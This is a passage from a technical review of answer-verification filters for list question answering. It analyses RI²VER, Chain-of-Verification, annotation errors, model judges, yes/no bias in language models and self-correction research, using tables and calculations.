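Both Llama models used the same verifier and retriever, so the gap between 22% and 58% must come from their candidate answers. The difference is clearer in rough counts for a question with 13 correct answers.

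| Reader | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 9.0 → 7.8 | 79 → 17 |
| Llama 70B | 8.6 → 7.7 | 22 → 13 |

The two Llamas' lists are very different before filtering and similar afterward. The filter deletes about 62 wrong candidates from the smaller Llama's list and fewer than ten from the larger one's. Most of those 62 were probably blunders like *A Railway Collision*, which the larger Llama makes less often. The larger Llama's wrong answers are more plausible on average, so a check is more likely to pass them.

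The verifier's size probably also matters, since it has only 8 billion parameters and the larger reader has 70 billion. When a passage misleads the larger reader, the verifier will often make the same mistake when it rereads that passage. A larger verifier might do better, but Chen and colleagues used only the smaller Llama as the verifier.

Later studies of related systems also found that the benefit of checking depends on the model being checked. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) reports on a model that judged other models' answers to more than 15,000 questions, mostly from exam-style tests. The judge's reliability varied with the task, the model that generated the answers, and how rare correct answers were. An estimate like $b \approx 0.22$ may therefore not hold for a different pairing of reader and verifier.

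Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, studied a filter that deletes retrieved passages before a model answers questions that need several passages. Scoring each passage separately against the full question made the answers worse than no filtering, across three datasets, three model sizes and two prompts. The harm was greater for more capable models. The scores barely separated useful passages from useless ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this separation measured 0.52 to 0.64, compared with 0.95 on questions that one passage can answer. Scoring each passage against a smaller sub-question fixed the problem. RI²VER already checks conditions separately, which may be part of why it helps even the larger Llama.

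It is also possible that many of the surviving "errors" are correct answers missing from the answer key. A good verifier should pass these, so improving the filter would not remove them.

### How many of the remaining errors are real?

From each collection, Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 100 answers that the smaller Llama had proposed, the filter had kept, and the answer key had marked wrong. An annotator with internet access spent up to five minutes on each answer.

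| Verdict | QAMPARI | RoMQA | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly wrong | 38% | 52% | *The Duchess and the Dirtwater Fox*, as a film that Mel Brooks wrote and directed |
| Correct but missing from the key | 12% | 26% | Sam Most, as a flute player who didn't die in Munich |
| Another name for an answer in the key | 13% | 6% | "Mésoscaphe", for a Giovanola product that the key lists as "Auguste Piccard" |
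| Vaguer than the key | 5% | 7% | "Asteroids", as what Annibale de Gasparis discovered, where the key names each asteroid |
| More specific than the key | 32% | 9% | The AP Statistics exam, as a College Board examination, where the key has "Advanced Placement exams" |

Chen and colleagues attribute 62% of the errors on QAMPARI and 48% on RoMQA to poor annotation, so their conclusion that it causes more than half of the errors holds only for QAMPARI. The figures also depend on how specific an answer must be to count as correct. Most people would accept the AP Statistics exam, but "asteroids" gives the user almost no information. If we count only missing answers and alternative names, the answer key is clearly at fault for 25% of the apparent errors on QAMPARI and 32% on RoMQA.

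Under that strict count, the smaller Llama's filtered precision on QAMPARI would be about 49% instead of 31%. If all four kinds of disputed answer counted as correct, it would be about 74%. For RoMQA, the range is 42% to 56%, up from 15%. Finding 38 truly wrong answers in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 29% to 48%. Answers the annotator couldn't decide on within five minutes counted as truly wrong, which makes the estimate of real errors slightly too high. On the other hand, if a list already contains "Auguste Piccard", then "Mésoscaphe" is a duplicate and shouldn't count as a second correct answer.

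The hand check also changes the estimate of the filter's strength. Of the 17 "wrong" answers left on the smaller Llama's list for an average question, 38%, or between six and seven, are real errors, and the other ten or eleven are disputed. If disputed answers pass the checks as often as right ones do, the list had about 12 disputed answers and 67 real errors before filtering, and the filter kept only about 10% of the real errors rather than 22%.

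Nobody has hand-checked the larger Llama's answers. If it proposed the same 12 disputed answers, only about ten of its 22 "wrong" candidates were real errors, and about two of those survived the filter. The survival rate for real errors would then be around 20%, far below the 58% that the key implies. The 20% could easily be off by a factor of two, because it comes from subtracting one rough number from another. Still, it suggests that faults in the key could explain much of why the filter looks weak with the larger Llama.

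### Exact match and model judges

A model can replace exact match as the scorer because it can recognise that two names refer to the same thing. Chen and colleagues tried this on QAMPARI with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each predicted answer, the model had to give the number of the matching answer in the key or reply "None". The results below are for the smaller Llama.

| Method | F1, exact match | Precision, judge | Recall, judge | F1, judge |
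|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reading | 28.10 | 30.49 | 46.25 | 31.98 |
| Independent reading | 16.28 | 12.75 | 76.48 | 18.53 |
| RI²VER | 36.33 | 36.74 | 68.14 | 42.73 |

All the scores are higher by the judge than by exact match, and RI²VER's lead over joint reading grows from 8.2 to 10.8 points. The filter multiplies the odds by an estimated 4.0 under both scoring methods, so the improvement isn't an artefact of strict string matching.

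The judge only compares predictions with the answers in the key, so it can't fix an incomplete key, and Sam Most would still count as wrong. It also has no principled way to decide whether "iPhone 15" or "electronics" should match "iPhone". These problems are probably why precision rises by only five points, to 36.7%, well below the 49% that even the strict hand count implies. Chen and colleagues call this a pilot and did not test the judge's decisions against human ones.

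Model judges can be worse than exact match if they have to do too much at once. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) compared scoring methods on GPT-4o's answers to 500 questions from each collection. Each method had to decide whether GPT-4o's response covered each answer in the key, including the supporting facts. F1 measures how well a method made these decisions, from 0 to 1.

| Scoring method | QAMPARI | RoMQA |
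|---|---|---|
| Exact match on the name | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| A model judge given both full lists in one prompt | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Step by step: find likely matches, then check each one | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The single-prompt judge found most of the real matches but also reported many false ones. It often matched an answer in the key to itself instead of to an answer in GPT-4o's response. The reference labels in this comparison came from another model, Llama 3.3 70B. On a sample of 80 QAMPARI pairs, Llama agreed with the human majority about as well as the human annotators agreed with one another. Ardestani and colleagues did not run this check for RoMQA.

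GPT-4o-mini's task in the RI²VER test falls between these two designs, since it judged one prediction at a time but had to pick from the whole key. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) uses a simpler design, which first matches each returned item with its closest counterpart in the key by word overlap, then asks a model whether the two mean the same thing. The resulting F1 scores had a correlation of 0.965 with scores from human grading of 3,313 list items, though the model was slightly stricter than the human graders. A judge with only 4 billion parameters gave nearly the same scores as the standard one with 120 billion, so this kind of scoring doesn't need a large model. As with any method that relies on a fixed key, it can mark correct answers wrong if the key omits them, and each *ListQA* key comes from a single Wikipedia table.

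### Newer results and other kinds of text

No one seems to have published a replication of RI²VER or a newer F1 score for complete answer lists on QAMPARI or RoMQA. The closest recent results are from Qian and colleagues, who worked on finding passages. For each QAMPARI question, their best system retrieved 100 passages, which together contained an average of 68.7% of the correct answers. This figure measures how many answers are available to find, so it isn't comparable with the F1 scores above.

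Qian and colleagues compared newer models as passage verifiers. About 21% of the passages contained a correct answer. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, accepted 55% of these useful passages, and 50% of the passages it accepted were useful. Their usual verifier, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepted 74% of the useful passages, but only 34% of the passages it accepted were useful. By the odds formula, GPT-5-nano multiplied the odds by about 3.8 and Qwen by about 1.9, which is no better than the old Llama did on the smaller reader's candidates. This suggests that a newer verifier isn't necessarily a stronger filter, although judging passages is a different task, and Qian and colleagues counted any passage with an answer's name in it as useful, even if it mentioned the name for some other reason.

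Readers have improved since 2024. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested 34 models on 9,045 questions with three to ten answers each. In the closed-book setting, GPT-5.4 was the best model without extended reasoning, with an F1 of 36.5%. When they supplied the Wikipedia page that contained the answers, F1 rose from 34.6% to 84.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 16.0% to 80.5% for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. These questions are easier than QAMPARI's in one respect, because all the answers to a question are on one page instead of scattered over dozens. But when a reader is this accurate, a filter has few errors to remove, so the correct answers it wrongly deletes matter more.

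All of RI²VER's results come from Wikipedia text and from questions built largely out of structured data. This setting suits the method because a condition like "directed by" turns easily into one true-or-false check, and because the answers are named entities, many with their own articles that the second search can find. A question such as "What are the main criticisms of this policy?" has neither advantage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the narrow scope and suggest trying other text collections.

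*From Voting to Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar design for biomedical questions. One agent extracts candidates from the supplied text, and a later agent checks the list for unsupported, missing and duplicate items. With GPT-5.2, this approach had the best average precision, recall and F1 on list questions from BioASQ, a biomedical competition. Those scores are for the whole four-agent pipeline, so they don't isolate the effect of the checking step.

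## Can a model catch its own wrong answers, and do yes/no questions help?

When the smaller Llama is the reader in RI²VER, it later has to reject its own wrong answers, such as *A Railway Collision*, and it might repeat its mistakes.

Checking is easier, though. The reader has to search a passage for names, and its prompt encourages it to find some. The verifier gets one name and one claim, and its prompt omits the earlier list, so it has no previous answer to stay consistent with. In RI²VER, it may also get a passage the reader never received, which is the only change that adds information. The other changes can help only if the model already had what it needed to reject the item and didn't use it. Experiments without retrieved text measure how often that happens.

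### Chain-of-Verification

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early experiment. One model carries out all four steps of the method without searching for anything. The paper's example is a request for a list of politicians born in New York.

1. The model drafts a list, which includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
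2. It reads the request and the draft, and writes verification questions such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers those questions: Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump, Boston for Bloomberg.
4. It reads the draft along with the questions and answers, and writes a new list without Clinton and Bloomberg.

The variants differ in what the model can read during step 3. In the joint version, a single prompt covers steps 2 and 3, so the model can still read the draft when it answers its questions and may repeat the draft's mistakes. The two-step version answers all the questions in a new prompt without the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either. RI²VER's checks are factored in this sense.

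Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on Llama 65B, a 2023 model from Meta, with two sets of list questions. The first has 56 questions built from Wikidata, all of the form "Who are some [profession]s who were born in [city]?" Each has about 600 known answers. The second set has 55 questions built from single Wikipedia categories in QUEST, such as "Name some Mexican animated horror films".

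| Method | Right items per question, Wikidata | Wrong items per question, Wikidata | Precision, Wikidata | Precision, categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

(Their item counts for the category questions don't match these precisions. The two-step counts, for example, would give 0.49.)

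On the Wikidata questions, the two-step version more than doubled precision and removed 77% of the wrong items. It also lost 36% of the right ones, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call "a relatively small reduction". RI²VER removed a similar share of the smaller Llama's wrong candidates and lost about one in seven right ones, though it used a newer model, different questions and retrieved text.

These averages come from small counts. Over 56 questions, the drafts contained about 33 right items and 165 wrong ones, and the two-step version left about 21 right and 38 wrong. The revised answers averaged about one item each, though the questions had hundreds of correct answers. The factored version left only six more wrong items than the two-step version, which is weak evidence that either is better. The joint version left about 17 more wrong items than the two-step version, which is better evidence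 that hiding the draft helps.

Because the last step rewrites the answer, the method can also add or correct items. On 418 questions with a few short answers each, the factored version raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46. The method also made biographies more accurate, especially when the model also compared each fact in the draft with the matching answer and labelled it consistent or inconsistent. An automatic fact-checking score rose from 55.9 to 71.4, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. PerplexityAI, a system that retrieves text, still did better on the rarest facts.

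### Is the model really better at single questions?

Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute these gains to models answering short, specific questions more accurately than they write long answers. As evidence, they report that about 17% of the items in the Wikidata drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly.

The two percentages measure different things. The 17% is the share of listed people who were born in the right city, and the 70% is the share of questions about those people that the model answered correctly. If the model lists Clinton as born in New York but then correctly gives her birthplace as Chicago, the first figure goes down and the second goes up. A model could list politicians at random, hardly any of them from the right city, and still answer every question about their birthplaces correctly.

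A fairer comparison would score the decision to keep or drop each item. Assuming that the two-step version only deleted items, it kept 0.38 right items and dropped 2.27 wrong ones out of 3.54 per question, so about 75% of its decisions were correct. Deleting everything would have scored 83%, because that share of the items was wrong, so the share of correct decisions is a poor measure of skill here. The survival rates are more informative. The model kept 64% of the right items and only 23% of the wrong ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent.

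One plausible reason is that the check only requires recalling a politician's birthplace, which is easier than listing the politicians born in a city. Most texts that mention Clinton's birthplace are about her, and a model can learn the fact from them. Far fewer texts list politicians by city of birth.

### Open questions or yes/no questions

"Where was Hillary Clinton born?" is an open question. Dhuliawala and colleagues also tried yes/no questions, which include the claim itself, as in "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" On the 55 category questions, the factored version had a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. In the joint version, both had 0.15. (A fixed template asking whether the item answers the original question did slightly worse, at 0.16 when factored.)

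This is weak evidence against yes/no questions. The factored version with open questions returned between 110 and 130 items, so a gap of 0.03 amounts to three or four items. Each precision has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than the gap. Dhuliawala and colleagues also don't report recall for this comparison, so the yes/no version could have kept more of the correct items.

Dhuliawala and colleagues add two examples from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It correctly answered that the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born on 29 July 1957, but said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957. It also correctly gave Washington as John F. Kennedy Jr.'s birthplace, but when asked whether he was born in Boston, it said yes and then named the Washington hospital where he was born. Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that the model tends to agree with whatever the question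 proposes. They chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

ChatGPT had no text to consult in these examples, whereas RI²VER's verifier reads passages. No one seems to have published a test that gives both kinds of question the same retrieved evidence. The closest is *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), which compares several ways of breaking a claim into questions. The best improved average F1 by 3.6 points over searching with the claim alone, and the differences between the methods were small. The methods differ in more than the form of their questions, so the results don't show which form works better.

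Open and yes/no questions each have practical advantages. An open question doesn't include the claim, so the model can't just agree with it, and the answer may supply a correction. But a further step has to compare the answer with the claim and work out, for instance, that Queens is in New York. And open questions work best for facts with a single value, such as a birthplace. "Where did Renée Longy teach?" can have several correct answers, so a reply that mentions only Juilliard doesn't show whether she also taught at Curtis.

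The question "Was Renée Longy employed at Curtis Institute of Music?" avoids that problem. It also makes a more precise search query, and the system can read the verdict from the probabilities of two words. These are strong reasons to prefer yes/no questions for a filter that makes hundreds of checks per question. The main risk is that a model's bias toward "yes" or "no" directly affects every verdict. Poorly framed questions of any kind can also introduce false premises, according to *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024).

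### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever the question proposes, which is called acquiescence bias. Larger studies have mostly found that language models tend to disagree instead, although the ChatGPT examples resemble the human bias.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models the same legal texts with differently worded questions. A neutral question offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void", and a yes/no version asked "Is this clause valid?" In English, the yes/no wording increased the number of negative answers for every model, by 31% to 203%. Llama 3.1 8B, which RI²VER uses for checking, chose the negative option for 14% of the neutral questions and answered "no" to 41% of the yes/no questions. Results in German and Polish had no clear pattern. The extra negative answers were often correct, so they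 did not always reduce accuracy.

Braun concludes that the models prefer the word "no" whatever it means, because they also said "no" to many questions of the form "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" The counts don't fit this explanation well. Llama 3.1 8B picked "valid" or its equivalent 2,915 times when the question was neutral. If it were consistent, it would have answered "no" about as often when asked if it disagreed, and a preference for the word would have raised that count. It answered "no" only 1,390 times. The model may instead have been rejecting the proposed claim, or it may have had trouble with the word "disagree". A filter with positively worded checks will reject more candidates whether the model prefers the word "no" or tends to reject proposed claims.

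Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, separated the word from its meaning more carefully. They asked each question once as a yes/no question and once as a choice between two statements labelled A and B. For each format, they subtracted the accuracy on questions where the correct answer is "yes" from the accuracy on questions where it is "no". A positive difference $\Delta$ means that the model leans towards the negative answer. Their bias score is

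$$\text{bias} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{yes/no}} - \Delta_{\text{A/B}}\right)$$

so it counts only the part of the lean that comes from having to say "no".

They tested four models, again including Llama 3.1 8B, on seven datasets. The bias toward "no" was strongest on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge, with a positive score in 24 of 28 cases. Including relevant text in the prompt reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Instructions to reason step by step usually increased it, which is a reason to be cautious about verifiers that write an explanation before answering, even though doing so helped in the *ThinknCheck* experiment described earlier.

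These results suggest that a closed-book check on an obscure person will often come out as "no" whether or not the claim is true. RI²VER's passages should reduce this problem. Its verifier also chooses between "True" and "False" rather than "yes" and "no", and no one has measured whether those words produce the same bias.

Several newer studies also found a lean towards "no". *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean in every model it tested on yes/no datasets. Larger models were usually less biased, though Song and colleagues found no strong link with size. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), all 48 combinations of model and language leaned towards "no" on plainly worded questions, by 11 percentage points on average.

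Other recent results are less uniform. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested ten leading models on moral dilemmas and found that such biases were widespread but differed in kind between models. Anyone who replaces a filter's verifier should therefore measure the new model's yes/no bias.

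Even a slight lean towards "no" can remove many more correct candidates, because a candidate has to pass every check. In the earlier example with three checks, lowering a correct candidate's chance of passing each one from 95% to 90% would cut its chance of passing all three from 86% to 73%. A lean towards "yes" would let more wrong candidates through.

A common way to correct a model's bias toward one answer is to measure how it answers when the input has no content, then adjust the cut-off to compensate. This would not work for RI²VER because its instructions make "False" the correct verdict when the passages are uninformative. A high rate of "False" on empty input could therefore reflect either bias or correct use of the instructions. Setting a better cut-off would require candidates already known to be right or wrong.

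### Self-correction without outside evidence

The Chain-of-Verification results are part of a wider debate about self-correction, where a model reviews and may change its own answer. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way unless someone told them which answers were wrong. Kamoi and colleagues argued in a 2024 survey that the literature overstated the benefits, partly because of unfair comparisons. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) is more positive, reporting gains both with and without outside sources, though steadier gains with them.

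*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. In the study, five recent models revised their answers without outside help. The gains were largest on SAT, a logic puzzle that requires setting variables to true or false so that a formula holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and it turned no more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong in any model.

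On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, revision changed up to 13.25% of answers from right to wrong. The highest share was for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of multiple-choice questions, where revision corrected 12.75% of answers, so accuracy fell slightly. Across the subtasks of one benchmark, gains were larger where a model could check an answer against explicit criteria, and close to zero or negative on subtasks like recommending films.

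A list filter makes its task more like SAT by turning the question into explicit conditions. But a SAT formula contains everything needed to check a solution, while answering "Was David Effron employed at the Juilliard School?" requires a fact about the world that the model may not know and can't get by rereading the question.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B on factual questions of this kind, covering molecular formulas, crystal structures and formation energies (the energy absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements). Neither Chain-of-Verification without tools nor asking the models to criticise and revise their own answers improved results on any of the three topics. On formation energies, self-criticism corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55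 right ones wrong.

Polat and colleagues then had a program compare the models' claims with chemical databases and return the correct value whenever a check failed. Errors in molecular formulas fell from 22% to 4%. They explain the result with a simple formula. If a share $e_0$ of the answers is wrong, the checker catches a share $r_d$ of those, and the model successfully repairs a share $r_p$ of the ones caught, then the remaining error rate is about

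$$e_1 = e_0\,(1 - r_d\, r_p)$$

or $0.22 \times (1 - 0.82 \times 0.97) \approx 0.045$ with their measured values. (The full version adds a term for right answers that the process spoils.) The models repaired 80–97% of the errors that the databases caught, so most of the variation between tasks came from how many errors the checker noticed. A list filter doesn't need the repair step, because it can simply delete the item, but it still has to notice the error.

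Polat and colleagues tried to detect errors in formation energies without a database by flagging answers when a model gave different values in repeated attempts. This worked poorly. For Claude Sonnet 5, it flagged 94% of the answers, including 94% of the correct ones, so deleting every flagged answer would have removed nearly the whole list.

### Does it matter whose answer it is?

Models sometimes fail to correct an error that they could recognise. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. For example, when a user states that 1 + 1 is 3, a model will usually object. When the same statement appears as the start of its own reply, it often stops there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

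$$1 - \frac{\text{success rate when the error is the model's}}{\text{success rate when the error is the user's}}$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models that don't reason at length before answering. For Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 83% to 97% on three sets of problems. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the blind spot in the other models, which suggests they had the necessary knowledge.

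RI²VER partly avoids this problem because it gives the verifier each candidate in a new question instead of as the model's own earlier words. The benefit may be modest, though. Tsui planted the errors in the main experiment, but models caught only 4.3–10.8% of their own errors when these were presented in a user's message. They may not have known enough to correct the rest.

A different model may therefore work better as the verifier, because it is less likely to have the same gaps. In *PROVE* (2026), a system that looks for errors in answers about medical images, every model was worst at judging its own answers. The AUROC was 0.726 when models checked their own answers and 0.821 when they checked one another's. AUROC is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Rakshit and Flanigan (2025), in *Multi-LLM Verification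 for Question Answering under Conflicting Contexts*, also found that choosing the best answer from several different models improved results when the retrieved texts disagreed.

RI²VER's own results can't show whether this applies to list filtering, because Chen and colleagues used the same verifier for every list.

### Confidence when several answers are right

A popular way to spot doubtful answers is to ask a model the same question many times and see how often it gives the same reply. This can go wrong when a question has several correct answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give the example of asking for an over-the-counter drug for a headache. Suppose a model names ibuprofen twelve times out of twenty, acetaminophen six times, and something wrong twice. It is right 90% of the time, but "acetaminophen"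 gets a confidence of only 30%.

They wrote 12,000 questions that each ask for one item and have one, two, four or six correct answers. They then compared two measures of the model's confidence: agreement between repeated answers, and a true-or-false check, which uses the probability the model gives "True" when judging its own answer. The percentages below are for Llama 3.1 70B without retrieved text.

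| | One correct answer | Six correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 61.7 |
| Confidence from agreement | 51.3 | 35.9 |
| Confidence from true-or-false check | 79.2 | 75.4 |

Confidence based on agreement falls sharply even though the model is right more often. The true-or-false check holds up better because it is applied to one answer at a time, as a list filter is. But it is far too confident. On questions with one correct answer, the model gave its own answers a 79% chance of being true when only 48% were. So a model can tend to answer "no" in general and still be too ready to accept answers it has just given.

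The true-or-false check was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.73 on single-answer questions, compared with 0.80 for agreement. On questions with varying numbers of correct answers, the figures fell to 0.67 and 0.75. The check's average confidence was steadier than agreement's, but its ability to rank answers fell by about as much.

Performance improved to 0.76 and 0.71 when the prompt also included several of the model's other candidate answers. Chain-of-Verification, by contrast, did better with the draft hidden. The other candidates may help by giving the model a comparison, but they could also bring old mistakes back into the prompt. Wang and colleagues' own remedy, which adds up the probabilities of all the sampled answers, had the best AUROC on the mixed questions, at 0.77. It gives one confidence score for the whole question, so a filter can't use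 it to choose which items to delete.

### Training a model to check itself

All the methods so far rely on prompts. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to check their answers before replying. In each training example, a model answers a question, answers a related verification question without using its first answer, and then answers the original question again. The model replies if its two answers to the original question support each other, and otherwise declines to answer.

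Some of these examples contain false answers, which a model could learn if trained on them in the ordinary way. Altinisik and colleagues therefore left the false parts in the text but did not train the model to reproduce them.

On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the version of the training that excluded everything up to the last false part had these results, in percent of all questions:

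| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 77.0 → 74.7 | 22.0 → 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 79.9 → 75.8 | 14.8 → 9.7 |

Gemma's wrong answers fell by more than half, and it lost only 3% of its right ones. A simpler kind of training, which teaches a model to decline questions it previously got wrong, reduced Gemma's wrong answers further, to 6.9%, but also reduced its right answers to 64.3%.

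The training seems to depend on a model learning from examples of its own uncertainty. Gemma declined only 1.5% of the questions after learning from a Qwen model's examples, compared with about 15% after learning from its own. Altinisik and colleagues used questions with one answer and gave the models no retrieved text. Their models also accept or withhold a whole reply, whereas a list filter has to remove individual items.

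## What should the verification questions ask?

In RI²VER, the smaller Llama writes the verification questions, following a prompt that says what they may ask. The prompt includes this worked example from Chen and colleagues for the question "What film was directed by Radha Mohan and produced by Prakash Raj?":

1. Is "[answer]" a film?
2. Was the film "[answer]" directed by Radha Mohan?
3. Was the film "[answer]" produced by Prakash Raj?

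A film that Prakash Raj produced for another director passes the first and third checks but fails the second, so the filter drops it.

### The rules in the prompt

The prompt explains few of its rules, but the reasons for most can be inferred. Every question must be true-or-false because the verifier can only answer "True" or "False". The model must write two or three questions, starting with an easy one about category. The remaining one or two factual questions are enough for QAMPARI because its questions have at most two conditions.

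The same limit applies to RoMQA, where it can be too tight. One RoMQA question asks for Royal Society members who hold the Order of Australia and never worked for the University of Oxford. Its three conditions would need four checks. The model can get around this by putting a condition into the category question, as one RoMQA example does with 'Is "[answer]" a Sunni Islam figure?' But the category check uses only the passage that produced the candidate. A list of Order of Australia recipients may not mention the Royal Society, and a correct candidate would then fail.

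The factual questions must come only from the original question, without "inferred facts or external knowledge". Suppose the model knows that Radha Mohan works mainly in Tamil and adds "Is the film in Tamil?" Because a candidate must pass every check, the extra question can only remove candidates, and it may remove correct ones. This is especially likely because the verifier answers "False" whenever the passages don't contain a clear answer. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) describes a related problem in fact-checking, where splitting claims into yes/no questions made the verdicts worse, mainly because some questions were about side issues and misled the model.

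Before generating the verification questions, the model writes a short thought about what to check. In the film example, it notes that the answer should be a film and names the two conditions. This adds little time because the model does it only once per original question, whereas an explanation from the verifier would add time to every check.

Double quotation marks around the slot for the candidate show where the name begins and ends. They help with titles like *To Be or Not to Be*, which could otherwise be misread as part of the question.

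Chen and colleagues picked three worked examples by hand for each collection. The QAMPARI examples cover a simple question, an intersection question and a composition question. These examples may matter as much as the rules, since no rule explains how to handle a composition question and the model has to rely on the example.

### What the category question catches

The category question removes candidates that are the wrong kind of thing, such as Field Concert Hall in a list of employees. Composition questions seem especially likely to produce these errors. For "Who was director of a movie penned by Christina Hodson?", a useful passage might say that Hodson wrote *Bumblebee* and Travis Knight directed it. A model could mistakenly list the film as well as the director, and the check 'Is "[answer]" a director's name?' would remove the film.

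This check can't catch a wrong answer of the right type. When asked for graduates of Judge Memorial Catholic High School, the smaller Llama proposed P. Thomas Thornbrugh, a judge who graduated from Emporia State University. The passage doesn't mention the school, but it contains the words "Judge" and "graduates". Because Thornbrugh is a person, only the factual question could have caught the error, but it failed to do so.

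Verification questions catch more wrong answers when they ask about a more specific category. In *Mastering the ABCDs of Complex Questions*, Balepur, Huang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 split questions into true-or-false claims and check its own answers against them, without retrieved text. One question asked for an American actress in the film *Chaplin*, born on 4 December 1964. GPT-3.5 answered Robert Downey Jr., then accepted the false claim that he was born on that date, but correctly rejected the claim that he was an American actress. He would have passed a check that asked only whether the answer was a person.

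Balepur and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write a basic claim about the answer's type, such as "is a person", but left it out of their scores because it was almost always true. GPT-3.5 was answering trivia questions from memory and usually gave the right type of answer. Answers of the wrong type are probably more common in RI²VER, because its reader searches 200 passages for answers and many of those passages are irrelevant.

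Question-answering systems have checked answer types since the late 1990s. In *Type Checking in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Schlobach, Olsthoorn and de Rijke (2004) filtered answers to 839 geography questions by type, so that the river Liffey, for example, would be rejected as an answer to a question about cities. Correct answers rose from 244 to 292 with WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. They rose only to 271 when the researchers added two large databases of place names, partly because nearly every country shares its name with a town somewhere. When people checked the types by hand, the number of correct answers reached 331.

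IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, used types less strictly. It scored how well each candidate fitted the type in the question, a method called "type coercion", and combined that score with more than 100 other kinds of evidence. Welty, Murdock and colleagues (2012) compared scoring with filtering on 3,500 questions in *A Comparison of Hard Filters and Soft Evidence for Answer Typing*. Watson's accuracy was 65.5% with no type scores and 70.4% with all of them. When one type detector deleted every candidate that didn't match, accuracy fell to 55.3%, but when the same detector only contributed a score, it was 67.9%.

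RI²VER's category question deletes candidates outright, like the version of filtering that hurt Watson. But Welty and colleagues thought strict filtering reasonable for systems with an accuracy of about 50% or less, and the smaller Llama's unfiltered lists have a precision of 10%. RI²VER also avoids a weakness of Watson's detector, which recognised just over 100 types, covering less than half the questions. *Jeopardy!* clues use words like "scarefest" for a horror film, but a language model can write a category question for almost any wording.

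One test suggests that type checks alone remove only some errors. Kitzelmann (2026), in *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA*, added wrong items to lists of drugs that treat a disease. Checking each item's type against a biomedical database raised precision from 66% to 70%. The gain depends on how many of the added items were the wrong type, so it doesn't show how often models make that mistake on their own.

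### What each kind of question contributes

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the filter and measured how much F1 fell, using the smaller Llama as the reader. In the last row of the table, the verifier judged each candidate against the whole original question instead of generated questions.

| Version | Simple | Intersection | Composition | RoMQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full filter, F1 | 25.13 | 53.92 | 41.96 | 15.83 |
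| Without category questions | −1.16 | −0.74 | −4.30 | −0.63 |
| Without factual questions | −8.73 | −24.12 | −18.48 | −5.75 |
| Original question asked whole | −1.21 | −8.43 | −6.45 | −2.60 |

Factual questions matter most. Weighted by the number of questions of each type, removing them lowers the QAMPARI score by about 14.7 points, while removing category questions lowers it by 2.0 and asking the original question whole instead of splitting it lowers it by 4.2. Since the full filter adds 20 points for this reader, a single check against the whole question would still add nearly 16. Most of the benefit therefore comes from checking each candidate at all, and a smaller part from splitting the question.

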